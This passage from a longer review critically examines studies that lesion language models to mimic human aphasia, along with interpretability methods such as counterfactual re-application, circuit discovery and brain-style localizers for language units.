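Of the 166 features, seven are the shares of the response types, and five more, such as the total error rate, are calculated from those seven. Another 38 describe how long the answers are, how varied their words are, and how confident the model was in each token. The remaining 116 come from a separate language model and reflect how close in meaning the answers were to the correct names.

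Only the first 12 features are available for patients, because the researchers used only the clinical tallies of errors and had no equivalent of the model's token probabilities. Those 12 contain about six independent numbers, because the seven shares add up to 100% and the other five features are calculated from those shares.

The researchers retrained the network with different sets of features to see how much each contributed.

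| Estimate | All 166 features | The 12 available for patients | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact layer | 14.7% | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Within five layers | 77.7% | 37.5% | 27.5% |
| Extent (R²) | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Strength (R²) | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0 |

The network could estimate the extent of the damage about equally well from either set, and the strength less well. It could usually identify roughly which layer was damaged, but mainly by using features that no clinician records. With the error profile alone, it missed by an average of 12 layers in a 40-layer model.

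The odds formula from the first section shows that this is weak evidence. Suppose someone claims that the damage lies near layer 15. If that is true, the 12-feature network will place the damage within five layers of 15 about 37.5% of the time, compared with roughly 27.5% if the damage could be anywhere. The ratio is about 1.4, so a prediction in that range would raise someone's confidence in the claim from 50% to about 58%.

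### Applying the network to patients

The researchers estimated settings for the 278 patients using the full network, filling in the 154 missing features with their averages from the damaged models. They do not report how well the network locates known damage when those features are replaced with averages, though this would have been easy to check.

The estimates are hard to take literally. For the 12 stroke survivors who scored as not aphasic, the network still estimated that 39% of a layer's units were damaged on average, compared with 55% for people with Broca's aphasia, whose speech is halting and effortful. The estimated damaged layer averaged 12 for Broca's aphasia and 23 for anomic aphasia, a milder form in which people mainly struggle to find words. Of the 15 pairs of diagnoses, only this one differed reliably in layer.

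Neither study compared patients who had trouble with meaning to patients who had trouble with speech sounds, as Fridriksson and colleagues had proposed. The two studies also did not compare the estimated layers with the locations of the patients' lesions, though the BLUM study had used scans of more than 200 people from the same database.

### Putting the damage back

The August study tested whether the estimated settings reproduce the original errors. The researchers damaged a fresh copy of LLaVA as the network had estimated, gave it the naming test and compared the new error profile with the original, a procedure they call counterfactual validation. They did this for all 4,840 settings, with new random noise, and counted 81.4% as high-fidelity reproductions. They did not do it for the patients' estimated settings, so nobody knows whether those would reproduce the patients' errors.

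Estimates that identified the exact layer were no more likely to succeed than those that missed it. The researchers conclude that many layers perform functionally equivalent computations, so the amount of damage matters more than its location.

This conclusion is less secure than it sounds because their criterion mostly rewards matching the amount of damage. A reproduction counted as high-fidelity if its seven shares had a cosine similarity above 0.85 and a correlation above 0.90 with the original's. Both measures include correct answers, which dominate when damage is light. If one model gives 80% correct answers and 20% semantic errors, and another gives 80% correct answers and 20% neologisms, they make entirely different kinds of errors. But their cosine similarity is 0.94 and their correlation is 0.93, so the second model would count as a high-fidelity reproduction of the first.

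The researchers also reran the test with parts of the estimate replaced.

| Settings put back into the model | High-fidelity reproductions |
|---|---|
| Estimated layer, extent and strength | 79.9% |
| Random layer, estimated extent and strength | 62.8% |
| Estimated layer, average extent and strength | 42.4% |

The amount of damage mattered more than the choice of layer, but using a random layer still made the result 17 percentage points worse. The wrong layers in the original test probably did no harm because they were usually only a few layers off. The results therefore support the idea that nearby layers are often interchangeable on this test and count against the idea that all layers are.

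### How redundant the layers are

Work on other models supports limited redundancy between layers. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, copied the weights of one layer of GPT-2-Medium over those of another and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The change was small for 98 of the 276 pairs of layers, and nine of the ten most interchangeable pairs lay within layers 4 to 8. Pairs that included the first or last layer were never interchangeable. The pattern was similar in LLaVA, where the August network identified the exact layer 36% of the time for the first three layers, 10% for the next sixteen and about 20% for the last four.

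But whether two layers count as equivalent depends on the test. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers they could remove from three models with the least harm. The removable layers formed a block in the middle and later part of the model when they measured harm by how well the model predicted web text, but were more scattered when they used common-sense questions. Two layers of LLaVA might therefore produce the same mix of naming errors when damaged, yet do different work that a picture-naming test doesn't reveal.

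Errors are weak evidence for a claim about a particular layer when damage to other layers produces the same errors. Suppose a researcher claims that layer 15 handles word meaning, and finds that damaging it produces semantic errors. If damaging layer 22 produces the same errors, they give no reason to single out layer 15. Intact naming after damage to layer 15 would still count against the claim, because damaging a layer essential for word meaning should impair naming.

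Human errors seem to carry more information about the location of damage than the models' errors do. In the BLUM study, naming errors explained up to 26% of the variation in damage to a brain region. In the damaged models, the correlation between the true layer and the layer estimated from the 12 features was 0.31, which means the estimate explained about 10% of the variation. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the damage to a region also depends on the size of the stroke. But a difference would make sense, because all the layers of a language model adjust the same lists of numbers in turn, so damage to one layer affects every later layer. Brain regions are connected less uniformly, and damage to one can leave another route largely intact.

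### What a successful re-application proves

The researchers propose re-application as a general test for interpretability. Anyone who claims that an internal state causes a behaviour should create that state in a fresh copy of the model and see whether the behaviour follows. This is a good requirement, and a claim that fails it is doubtful. But a success shows only that the state is enough to produce the behaviour. Something else could have caused the same behaviour in the original model.

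The idea is also less new than they suggest. They list activation patching among the methods that only describe a model's internal state, but patching changes that state. Researchers copy activity recorded on one input into the model while it processes another, then check whether the output changes. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) applied it to small language models with two-step questions, such as one that leads through Simba, the hero of *The Lion King*, to the villain Scar. Copying the activity of 12 units from the simpler question about the film's main character often made the model answer "Simba", the result of the first step.

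Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. The full group changed the model's preferred answer in 28 cases across three models, and in 17 of those cases two subsets with no units in common could each change it alone. An explanation that named either subset would have passed the re-application test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) had found the same problem in small networks, where several circuits each reproduced a behaviour perfectly. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extended the finding to models with up to 1.4 billion weights and compared it to what biologists call degeneracy, in which different structures perform the same function.

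Another of Yavuz's experiments shows why the choice of control matters. Setting 12 units to zero reduced a model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random units did almost nothing. But the preference hardly changed when Yavuz instead gave the 12 units the activity they had on other capital questions. The units supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for any of these questions, and there was no sign that they stored facts about individual capitals.

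A suitable control for a claim about one layer of LLaVA would be to damage each of the other 39 layers too, adjusting the noise until the model got the same number of pictures right. The claim would gain support only if damage to the named layer reproduced the errors better than damage to the others did. The comparison should leave out correct answers and check which pictures the model got wrong.

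## Damaged language models scored on an aphasia test for text

Naming a picture takes one word, but many signs of aphasia appear only in longer speech. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and leave out small grammatical words, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. In January 2026, Wang, Zheng and colleagues reported in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* that they could push a language model towards either pattern by choosing which parts to damage. In May, Roll and colleagues published a much larger test and concluded that damaged models mostly break down differently from people with aphasia.

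### Damage aimed at a diagnosis

Wang and colleagues damaged two related models, OLMo and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its 16 layers contains 64 small networks called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. OLMo has no experts, so the researchers damaged single units in that model instead.

To decide what to damage, the researchers trained one copy of each model on 313 speech samples from people with Broca's aphasia and another on 63 samples from people with Wernicke's aphasia. The samples came from AphasiaBank, a research archive of recorded speech. At every training step, they multiplied each weight by its gradient, which measures how much a small change in the weight affects the model's error. They added up the sizes of these products for each expert or unit and took the top 2% as the "Broca" or "Wernicke" components. In OLMoE, that is about 20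 of 1,024 experts. They then silenced these components or overwrote their weights with random values.

The damaged models answered the Western Aphasia Battery items that work as text. The battery combines scores for speech, comprehension, repetition and naming into an Aphasia Quotient from 0 to 100, where anything above 93.8 counts as normal. Scores fell steadily as the damage grew from 0.5% to 2% of the components, and fell further than when the same share of components was damaged at random.

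This shows that the chosen components matter more than average ones. But the Aphasia Quotient measures how severe an impairment is and does little to identify its type, so a model that produces almost no text and one that writes fluent nonsense could get the same score. The undamaged models also scored only 93.97 to 94.82, so losing about one point was enough to count as aphasia.

The evidence about aphasia types is weaker. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell Broca-like from Wernicke-like sentences, and it assigned 80–95% of the models' sentences to the intended type. But those sentences came from the copies trained to imitate patients, not from the damaged models. For the damaged models, they report answers to only one question, "How are you today?" OLMoE with "Broca" damage answered "Yes", and OLMo with "Wernicke" damage answered "You are not an AI model."

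The method for choosing components is also a problem. A component with a large gradient times a large weight may matter for any text, including that of healthy speakers, and random damage doesn't control for this. A better control would be to train a third copy of the model on healthy people's speech and damage its highest-ranked components. In OLMo, the "Broca" and "Wernicke" components had very similar roles in grammar tests, and damaging either set lowered the score to about the same level, as expected if both sets matter for text in general.

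*Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) had earlier damaged experts involved in grammar to imitate Broca's aphasia and experts involved in meaning to imitate Wernicke's. It compared the models' answers to interviewers' questions with real patients' answers. Choosing the experts this way assumes what each type of aphasia consists of, so a resemblance would partly reflect that assumption.

### A test for systems that only read and write

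Roll, Kries and colleagues (2025), in *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)*, adapted a short clinical test for language models. With the help of speech-language pathologists, they removed everything that needs pictures, sound or gestures. Four kinds of task remain:

- writing a few sentences, for example about a first job
- choosing one word out of six, such as the animal with a mane
- answering yes or no to questions like "Do you cut the grass with an axe?"
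- copying words and sentences exactly

The battery scores free writing for 19 symptoms, each marked present or absent, and one answer can show several. Anomia, or word-finding failure, includes remarks like "I can't find the word for that." Empty speech is the use of vague words such as "stuff" and "things" in place of specific ones. Other symptoms include missing function words, invented words, repetition and drifting off the topic.

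Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, does the scoring. To check it, five speech-language pathologists marked 561 samples from patients and damaged models, 82 of which were each marked by two or three pathologists. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.286 between experts and 0.255 between Gemini and the experts' majority view, with common symptoms given more weight. Gemini is therefore nearly as reliable as an expert, but mainly because the experts often disagreed.

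### Removing weights from one matrix at a time

For the May study, Roll and colleagues damaged five models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, each with about a billion weights. Three had extra training in following instructions.

A layer in these models works in two steps. The first, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. Two grids of weights, the query and key matrices, determine which earlier tokens to draw on, and the value and output matrices determine what information to carry over. The second, the feed-forward step, processes each token's list of numbers separately, using three more matrices called gate, up and down.

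Each lesion affected one of these seven matrices in one layer. The researchers multiplied every weight by a random number that was either 0 or 1:

w′ = w × m, where m is 0 with probability s and 1 otherwise

The severity s was 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so the mildest lesions removed about a quarter of the matrix and the most severe removed all of it. About 2,500 lesions and 20 prompts produced 112,426 scored outputs, or 44,527 without duplicates. Gemini marked 21 symptoms, including two kinds of pause that the researchers left out when comparing models with people.

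Gemini also scored 6,000 passages from AphasiaBank in the same way. There were 1,000 passages for each of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from people without aphasia.

| Symptom | People | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Word-finding failure | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

Since a sixth of the human passages came from people without aphasia, the rates among patients are probably somewhat higher than these.

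Symptoms also combined differently in patients and models. This comparison used the 561 samples that pathologists marked, so it doesn't depend on Gemini. Among the 306 patient samples, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together, compared with three pairs among the 255 model samples. Fifty of the patient samples fitted the template of a classical syndrome, and none of the model samples did. If model samples fitted at the patients' rate of 16%, finding none in 255 would be practically impossible. However, the model samples came from damaged versions of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, and the damage was fairly mild, at 10–40%, so the models may have had too few symptoms to show a syndrome.

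Another test uses neither the scoring nor the models' own writing. Roll and colleagues measured the probability a Gemma model assigned to 50 passages by people with aphasia and 50 by people without it. If damage made the model more like a patient, the patients' passages should have become more probable relative to the others. The gap between the two groups was 0.56 standard deviations before the damage, 0.52 after removing a key matrix in layer 10, and 0.54 after removing a gate matrix in the same layer. This counts against a patient-like change, though only for two lesions in one model.

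### How much of the difference comes from the damage

The undamaged models had nearly the same symptoms as the damaged ones. In free writing, repetition loops, stock phrases and off-topic remarks each appeared, on average, in 33.4% of damaged models' answers and 32.3% of undamaged models' answers. For meaning-related symptoms, the averages were 4.3% and 4.4%. In people's stories, the averages were 14.2% for repetition loops, stock phrases and off-topic remarks, and 18.3% for meaning-related symptoms.

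Much of the difference between patients and damaged models therefore comes from how small language models normally behave. Averaging over all the lesions also hides the effects of the damage, because many lesions did very little. A fairer comparison would keep only lesions that clearly changed the output and subtract the symptoms that the undamaged model already had.

The loops largely come from greedy decoding, the method Roll and colleagues used, which always picks the most probable next token. Once a small model has written a sentence, the same sentence can become the most probable continuation. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (October 2026) penalised repetition because some undamaged models looped without the penalty. When Roll and colleagues sampled at random from Gemma's probable tokens and penalised repetition, the loops caused by gate damage disappeared.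 Loops and related symptoms also varied so much between models that the overall difference from humans on these symptoms might be zero. The evidence is stronger for differences in meaning, grammar, fluency and sound-related symptoms.

The way language models generate text also partly explains why they show almost no word-finding failure. A model always has a most probable next token and writes it even when it is a poor choice, whereas a person who can't find a word may pause or say so.

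Roll and colleagues argue that the symptoms of human aphasia depend on how the brain happens to be organised, not on the structure of language itself. Their results support this only weakly, because a model that can't hesitate or pronounce words would lack some of the symptoms even if it organised meaning and grammar exactly as a brain does.

### Attention, feed-forward and depth

Roll and colleagues found that damaging the models' feed-forward matrices caused symptoms about as often as damaging attention, with at least one symptom in 59.4% and 56.8% of answers respectively. But feed-forward damage more often led to unclear meaning, stock phrases and off-topic answers. With the gate matrix in its first layer removed, Gemma described a scene by repeating only the word "the". With an attention key matrix in a middle layer removed, the model still wrote good English but kept repeating "The boy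 is pushing the girl".

They measured the difference by taking the average gap between the two kinds of damage for each of the 21 symptoms, squaring the gaps, adding them up and taking the square root. The result was 3.73 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 5.66), about as large as the effect of raising the severity by one step. The difference grew to 8.05 points when they removed whole matrices. They also tried all 35 ways of splitting the seven matrices into a group of three and a group of four, and the split between feed-forward and attention gave the largest difference.

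The difference is real on average but too small to identify the type of a single lesion. A classifier given the symptoms of one lesion, in a model it had not been trained on, told attention damage from feed-forward damage 55.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The symptom labels are even less certain. A second scorer, Gemma 4, marked a subset of the outputs and found about as large a difference between key damage and feed-forward damage as Gemini did. But the two scorers disagreed about which symptoms became more common, and their patterns were negatively related (a cosine of −0.38). A third scorer, from the Qwen family, agreed with Gemini hardly better than chance. Simple counts, such as the share of repeated words, also separated the two kinds of damage without any AI scorer. The two steps therefore probably fail differently, but it is much less certain that feed-forward damage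 harms meaning in particular.

The symptoms also depended on which layers were damaged. Missing function words and shortened sentences were most common after damage to the very first layers, and several meaning-related symptoms peaked with damage in the first half of the model. False starts and sound-like spelling errors peaked with damage about 60% of the way through. Damage beyond about 70% had almost no effect. Roll and colleagues suggest that early layers determine meaning and grammar, and later layers determine the details of the wording. But they scaled each symptom to its own maximum, which makes rare symptoms look as prominent as common ones. The sound-related symptoms each appeared in only about 0.2% of outputs, so their peak is based on little data.

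Larger models were harder to impair. In a model with seven billion weights, damage to a single layer produced no symptoms. When the researchers damaged several layers at once, removing 25% of the gate weights caused loops in 41% of answers, while the same damage to the key matrices caused them in 2%. In a model with three billion weights, gate damage to an early layer lowered accuracy on a grammar test by 52.5 percentage points, while damage to the key and up matrices had almost no effect. These tests were small and don't establish whether the full set of differences exists in larger models.

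### Why there is always a nearest diagnosis

A damaged model can resemble one type of aphasia more than another without closely resembling either. Suppose two groups of patients and a damaged model have these invented symptom rates.

| Symptom | Broca's | Wernicke's | Damaged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 30% | 70% | 10% |
| Word-finding failure | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| Missing function words | 50% | 20% | 10% |
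| Repetition loops | 10% | 10% | 50% |

The distance between two columns is the square root of the summed squared differences:

- model to Broca's: √(20² + 30² + 40² + 40²) ≈ 67
- model to Wernicke's: √(60² + 30² + 10² + 40²) ≈ 79
- Broca's to Wernicke's: √(40² + 0² + 30² + 0²) = 50

The model's nearest diagnosis is Broca's aphasia, but it is further from the Broca group than the two patient groups are from each other. It also lacks the Broca group's main feature, the omission of function words. Broca's is the nearest match because the model's meaning is seldom unclear and most of its trouble is repetition, which neither group shows much. A study that reported only the nearest diagnosis would call the model Broca-like and miss these differences.

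Roll and colleagues compared the symptom profile of each group of people with the profile produced by damaging each matrix. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two profiles have the same proportions, however high the rates are. For example, rates of 40% and 20% have a similarity of 1 with rates of 2% and 1%. Broca's aphasia was closest to gate damage (0.67) and Wernicke's to up damage (0.59). The highest similarity was 0.81, between anomic aphasia and key damage, and it was the only one of the 42 that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yet the main symptom of anomic aphasia is word-finding failure, which the damaged models almost never showed. People without aphasia also resembled the models with key damage fairly closely (0.70).

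The diagnoses are an unreliable reference. Roll and colleagues point out that types of aphasia are not natural kinds, which are categories that exist however anyone classifies them, as chemical elements do. They cite work by Stephen Wilson and colleagues on recovery in the first year after a stroke. Patients with the same diagnosis can have quite different symptoms, and only 50 of the 306 patient samples fitted a classical syndrome. Some types are also hard to tell apart without a particular test. The Western Aphasia Battery distinguishes conduction from anomic aphasia by how well the patient repeats words, and the October study merged the two because unscripted speech didn't separate them well enough.

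A label such as "Broca's aphasia" can still help a clinician, but it covers a loosely defined group of patients. Matching a model to that group is weak evidence for any claim about what a particular part of the model does.

### Searching for the diagnosis

The October study looked for lesions that produce a chosen type of aphasia. The researchers first trained a classifier on transcripts of patients and healthy people retelling *Cinderella* and explaining how to make a sandwich. They added 259 outputs from broken models as a separate "scramble" class, so that stray brackets and endless loops would not be classified as aphasia. The classifier labeled 83.3% of new transcripts correctly.

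The search worked on attention heads, the parallel parts of a layer's attention step. The researchers switched off each head alone and ranked the heads by how strongly the classifier then favoured the target type. They then switched off heads cumulatively in that order until the classifier's probability for that type passed 50%, and restored any that were not needed. One lesion switched off 101 heads in a Llama-2 model, whose version of *Cinderella* then read "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." The classifier gave this an 89% probability of being Broca's aphasia.

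Across 11 models and two tasks, the search produced Broca's aphasia in 15 of 22 attempts and Wernicke's in 17. Two experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the damaged models' answers. But when the same models answered other prompts, only 1 of 184 answers showed the intended type of aphasia, though the damage still impaired their language in general. In patients, Broca's aphasia isn't limited to a single task such as retelling *Cinderella*. The search had found lesions that gave the desired result on the test it used, as had the search through 200,000 damaged models for the best match to each patient.

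The lesions for the two types also shared about 54% of their heads, three times as many as expected by chance. If switching off a head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made the answer more Wernicke-like too (a rank correlation of 0.93). This fits the suspicion that Wang and colleagues had mostly found components that matter for language in general.

The researchers had more success producing aphasic text without damaging the model. They recorded a model's average activity while it read patients' transcripts, subtracted the average for healthy speakers' transcripts, and added the difference to an intact model's activity as it wrote. On new prompts, at least one expert recognised the intended type in 44 of 76 answers for Broca's aphasia and 44 of 77 for Wernicke's. The models evidently carry information about what aphasic speech looks like in text, which can be used to make them imitate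 it. But this doesn't show which parts of a model would produce such text when damaged, just as a healthy actor's imitation of a patient doesn't show which parts of the brain produce aphasia when damaged.

### Two studies with opposite verdicts

Fridriksson and colleagues concluded that damaged models fail similarly enough to stroke patients for the brain to serve as a reference, while Roll and colleagues found that models and patients fail in largely different ways. The two studies differ in design at almost every step.

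| | Fridriksson and colleagues | Roll and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | One, with 13 billion weights | Five, with about 1 billion each |
| Damage | Random noise in one layer | Weights set to zero in one matrix of one layer |
| Task | Naming pictures, finishing sentences | Free writing, comprehension, copying |
| Scoring | One response type per answer, by fixed rules | Up to 21 symptoms per answer, by an AI model |
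| Damaged versions left out | Those with almost no errors, almost no responses or one kind of error | None in the main comparison |
| Match | Predicted brain damage resembles that of the five most similar patients | Symptom rates and combinations resemble those of patients overall |

The most important difference between the two studies is probably how they define a match. Fridriksson and colleagues looked for five similar patients for each damaged model, and a varied group of patients will often include some. Roll and colleagues asked whether the models as a group had the same symptoms as the patients as a group. Both results could be true of the same models, just as the invented model above has a nearest diagnosis but is still far from it.

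The two studies' tasks and scoring also push them towards different conclusions. On the sentence test, Fridriksson and colleagues recorded only the first word of the model's response. A model that wrote "goat goat goat" would therefore be scored as making one ordinary error, while the Text Aphasia Battery would score it as a repetition loop. Fridriksson and colleagues also put every wrong answer into a category devised for patients. Roll and colleagues kept the barely changed and broken-down versions of the model that the other study filtered out.

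The type of damage may explain why a single damaged layer caused many errors in the model with 13 billion weights and none in the one with seven billion. Setting a layer's weights to zero shrinks or removes its adjustment to the lists of numbers, so the lists pass on largely intact. Noise makes the layer add something wrong instead. It multiplies the typical size of the affected weights by √(1 + σ²), or about 1.9 at σ = 1.6, whereas setting half the weights to zero multiplies it by about 0.7. The noise also reached more of the layer, since Roll and colleagues damaged only one matrix at a time.

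Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by running both tests on the same damaged models. They could run the Text Aphasia Battery on Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA, and the ten-item sentence test on the five small models. If Vicuna resembled the patients on the sentence test but not on the battery, model size could not explain the disagreement.

The studies also disagree about the earliest layers. Fridriksson and colleagues found layers 1 to 5 of 40 the most robust, while Roll and colleagues found early layers the most important. Model size is probably not the reason, because the same model gave the opposite result in the July study by Fridriksson's group. Both the difference in noise and the filter in the first study may have contributed to that reversal. If strong damage to an early layer stops the model from producing text, the filter removes those versions and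 leaves the early-layer versions that still worked. This would explain the result only if the researchers compared the layers after filtering.

The first study and the May study roughly agree on errors of meaning, since layers 8 to 20 of 40 lie in the first half of the model. The findings on invented words are less consistent. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* reports that invented words in the July study came mainly from damage to late layers, while Roll and colleagues found them mostly after damage to the first half.

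## Finding a model's language units with a method from brain imaging

Researchers who compare models with stroke patients start with the damage and look at which abilities fail. With brain imaging, researchers can instead first use a localizer, a short contrast task, to find the regions that respond to one kind of processing, and later test whether the ability depends on them. Since 2024, several groups have run localizers on language models, and their results support different conclusions about how much the method can show.

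### Sentences against made-up words

To find a person's language regions, neuroscientists scan their brain while they alternate between reading sentences and lists of non-words such as "ot momp vo detlerence". Both tasks involve looking at letters, so regions that only handle vision respond to both. The researchers compare the two responses in each voxel and keep the voxels that respond more to sentences. Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues introduced this version in 2010. They locate the regions separately in each person because the exact coordinates of language areas vary between brains, and averaging across people would blur them into neighbouring areas.

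The voxels that pass this test lie mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, and neuroscientists call them the language network. The network responds to speech as well as text, and it looks similar in speakers of different languages. It responds only weakly to non-words, music and arithmetic. Reading computer code relies mainly on the multiple demand network, which becomes more active as tasks of many kinds get harder. Thinking about what other people believe engages a third set of regions, the theory of mind network. Its localizer contrasts stories about a person's false belief with stories about an outdated photograph or map.

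Lesion evidence supports the same conclusion, since patients with damage confined to the language areas can often still calculate, reason and work out what others believe. The broad separation of language from reasoning therefore has good support, but the details are more controversial. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) point out in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that some neuroscientists think this work relies too heavily on functional MRI, and others doubt that the form of language can be separated from its use.

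Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues applied the separation between language and thought to AI in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023). They distinguish formal competence (getting grammar and word forms right) from functional competence (using language to reason, recall facts or follow a story). In people, the language network supplies only formal competence. Researchers can test whether a language model separates the two in the same way.

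### The same contrast in a language model

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave language models 240 sentences and 240 lists of non-words from the brain experiments. They recorded the activity of every unit in the output of every layer and calculated a t-value for each unit:

t = (average for sentences − average for non-words) ÷ √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the unit's activity in the two conditions. A high t-value means the unit is reliably more active for sentences. The 1% of units with the highest values became the model's "language units". Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 4,096 units, or 131,072 in total, so it has about 1,310 language units.

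The researchers then removed these units from ten models and repeated the tests. As a control, they removed the same number of units chosen at random from the rest, in three separate draws. These are the average scores across the ten models, in percent.

| Test | Intact | Top 0.125% removed | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (picking the acceptable sentence of two) | 82.7 | 71.7 | 58.7 | 80.8 |
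| SyntaxGym (grammar) | 80.8 | 62.8 | 34.4 | 78.0 |
| GLUE (broader understanding) | 56.5 | 48.5 | 41.3 | 54.0 |

Guessing on BLiMP gives 50%, so without their language units the models could barely tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. When asked to continue "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B wrote "fool" over and over without its language units, but still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when random units were removed instead.

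The averages hide large differences between models. Removing 46 units from Gemma-2B lowered its BLiMP score from 81% to 56%, while removing 163 from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score from 82% to 80%.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also found that the language units respond to new material much as the brain's language network does. The units were most active for sentences and least active for scrambled non-words, with scrambled real words and grammatical nonsense in between. They also responded more strongly to English than to equations and C++ code. The researchers had selected the units by contrasting sentences with non-words, so the highest and lowest responses are unsurprising, but the selection did not guarantee the intermediate responses or the stronger response to English than to code.

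Small sets of language units predicted activity in the human language network better than random units did. But the advantage was no longer significant when the sets included 0.5% or 1% of a model's units, and removing the 1% set did the most damage to the model.

The researchers also tried the other two brain localizers. They contrasted hard sums with easy ones for the multiple demand network, and ten false-belief stories with ten false-photograph stories for theory of mind. Only three of ten models showed the expected effect on mathematics, and only four on questions about beliefs.

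A more serious limitation is that a model without its language units cannot understand its input and so cannot do any task posed in words, as AlKhamissi and colleagues concede. In patients, the striking evidence is the abilities that remain after brain damage. Here, researchers cannot test what remains, so the experiment shows that the units are necessary for language but not that they are specific to it. AlKhamissi, who works at the Swiss university EPFL, suggests in an EPFL news item that researchers use a model that also processes images. They could then check whether it still recognises objects or solves visual mathematics problems after losing its language units.

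### Were they language units at all?

Hanna and colleagues suggest that the results may be an artifact of setting units to zero to remove their contribution. Units are seldom at zero in normal operation, so this change can push the model into a state that never occurred in training. Its performance may then collapse regardless of what those units do.

Hanna and colleagues suspect that a few outlier units make this worse. Some units have activity up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and just rounding their values can ruin a model. They argue that a method based on differences in activity will tend to pick these units because their values are large. Removing them would wreck the model's language along with its other abilities.

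A unit's t-value doesn't depend on its scale. Multiplying the unit's activity by 20 multiplies both the difference between the averages and the standard deviations by 20, so t stays the same. Outlier units would therefore rank high only if they also distinguished sentences from non-words consistently, which some may do. That would fit the huge effect of 46 units in Gemma-2B. It would also fit another odd result in the same model, where removing a random 0.5% of units left BLiMP at 81% but removing a random 1% lowered it to 72%, perhaps because one of the larger draws included a few critical units. This explanation could easily be tested by choosing control units with equally large activity.

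Hanna and colleagues also criticize an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues, which identified a "core linguistic region" in language models, because nobody checked whether the damage was selective. The same criticism applies to AlKhamissi and colleagues, given what they concede about verbal tasks.

Comparing sentences with non-words creates a problem in language models that it doesn't create in brain imaging. A model's tokenizer usually splits a non-word into several tokens. AlKhamissi and colleagues cut every input off after 12 tokens to keep the lengths equal, so the model often received a nearly complete sentence in one condition and only the first few non-words in the other. A unit could also respond more strongly to sentences because their tokens are familiar and predictable, even if it has no particular role in grammar or meaning.

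### Looking for circuits instead

Hanna and colleagues tried a different method on five models with two to eight billion weights. They looked for circuits, the smallest sets of connections between a model's parts that are enough to perform a task. They used five formal tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five functional ones, such as naming a country's capital or keeping track of which object is in which box.

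For each task, they paired every input with a corrupted version that has a different correct answer. For example, "The keys on the cabinet" should lead to "are", and "The key on the cabinet" to "is". They estimated how much each connection contributes to the difference and added the most important ones to the circuit until the model kept at least 85% of its normal performance when every other connection carried its activity from the corrupted input. Such a circuit is sufficient for most of the task, which a localizer followed by ablation can't establish.

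If formal tasks shared one network, as they seem to in the brain, their circuits should overlap heavily. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of connections two circuits shared by the number found in at least one of them. The median was 0.15 between two formal tasks and 0.11 between a formal and a functional one. If each circuit had 100 connections, two formal tasks would share about 26, and a formal and a functional task about 20. By this measure, the models had no single region for grammar and word forms.

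Another measure was more favourable to the brain-like picture. The researchers ran each circuit on the other tasks and calculated how much of the model's performance it recovered:

recovery = (circuit − corrupted) ÷ (full model − corrupted)

Each term is a score on the task, and "corrupted" is the model's score when all its activity comes from the corrupted input. The median recovery was 11% when a formal circuit ran on another formal task and 14% when a functional circuit ran on another functional task. When the circuit and task were of different types, the medians were 1% and 5%. When the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed their own cluster.

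Hanna and colleagues prefer this measure because it gives important connections more weight, and they conclude that formal tasks share something that overlap doesn't capture. That seems fair, but a circuit that recovers 11% of the performance on another task is hardly a shared language system. Every circuit also included the feed-forward steps, at all depths of the model, which doesn't look like the brain's separate networks.

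### Locating arithmetic and other people's beliefs

Reasoning is a better test of selectivity than language, because a model can lose some of its ability to do arithmetic and still read the question. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, re-examined the two localizers that had given mixed results. The team, which included two researchers from the original study, tested 11 language models and five models that also process images, ranging from 3 to 90 billion weights.

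They compared three ways of choosing the 1% of units to set to zero: the most active units according to the localizer, the least active ones, and random ones, with 15 random draws per model. If the localizer works, removing the most active units should harm performance the most. It did not do significantly more harm than both controls on any of six benchmarks. On a set of mathematics problems, removing the least active units did significantly more harm than removing the most active units or random ones.

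A cross-over test also gave poor results. Units found by the arithmetic localizer should matter for arithmetic, and units found by the theory of mind localizer should matter for questions about beliefs. But on all three benchmarks about beliefs, removing the arithmetic units lowered scores more than removing the theory of mind units did.

Jamaa and colleagues conclude that their results cast doubt on the localizers, and the cross-over result is hard to dismiss. The finding about the least active units is less clear. Setting a unit to zero should change almost nothing if its value is already close to zero, so these units probably had values further from zero. Some may have had large negative values, which would make them a poor inactive control.

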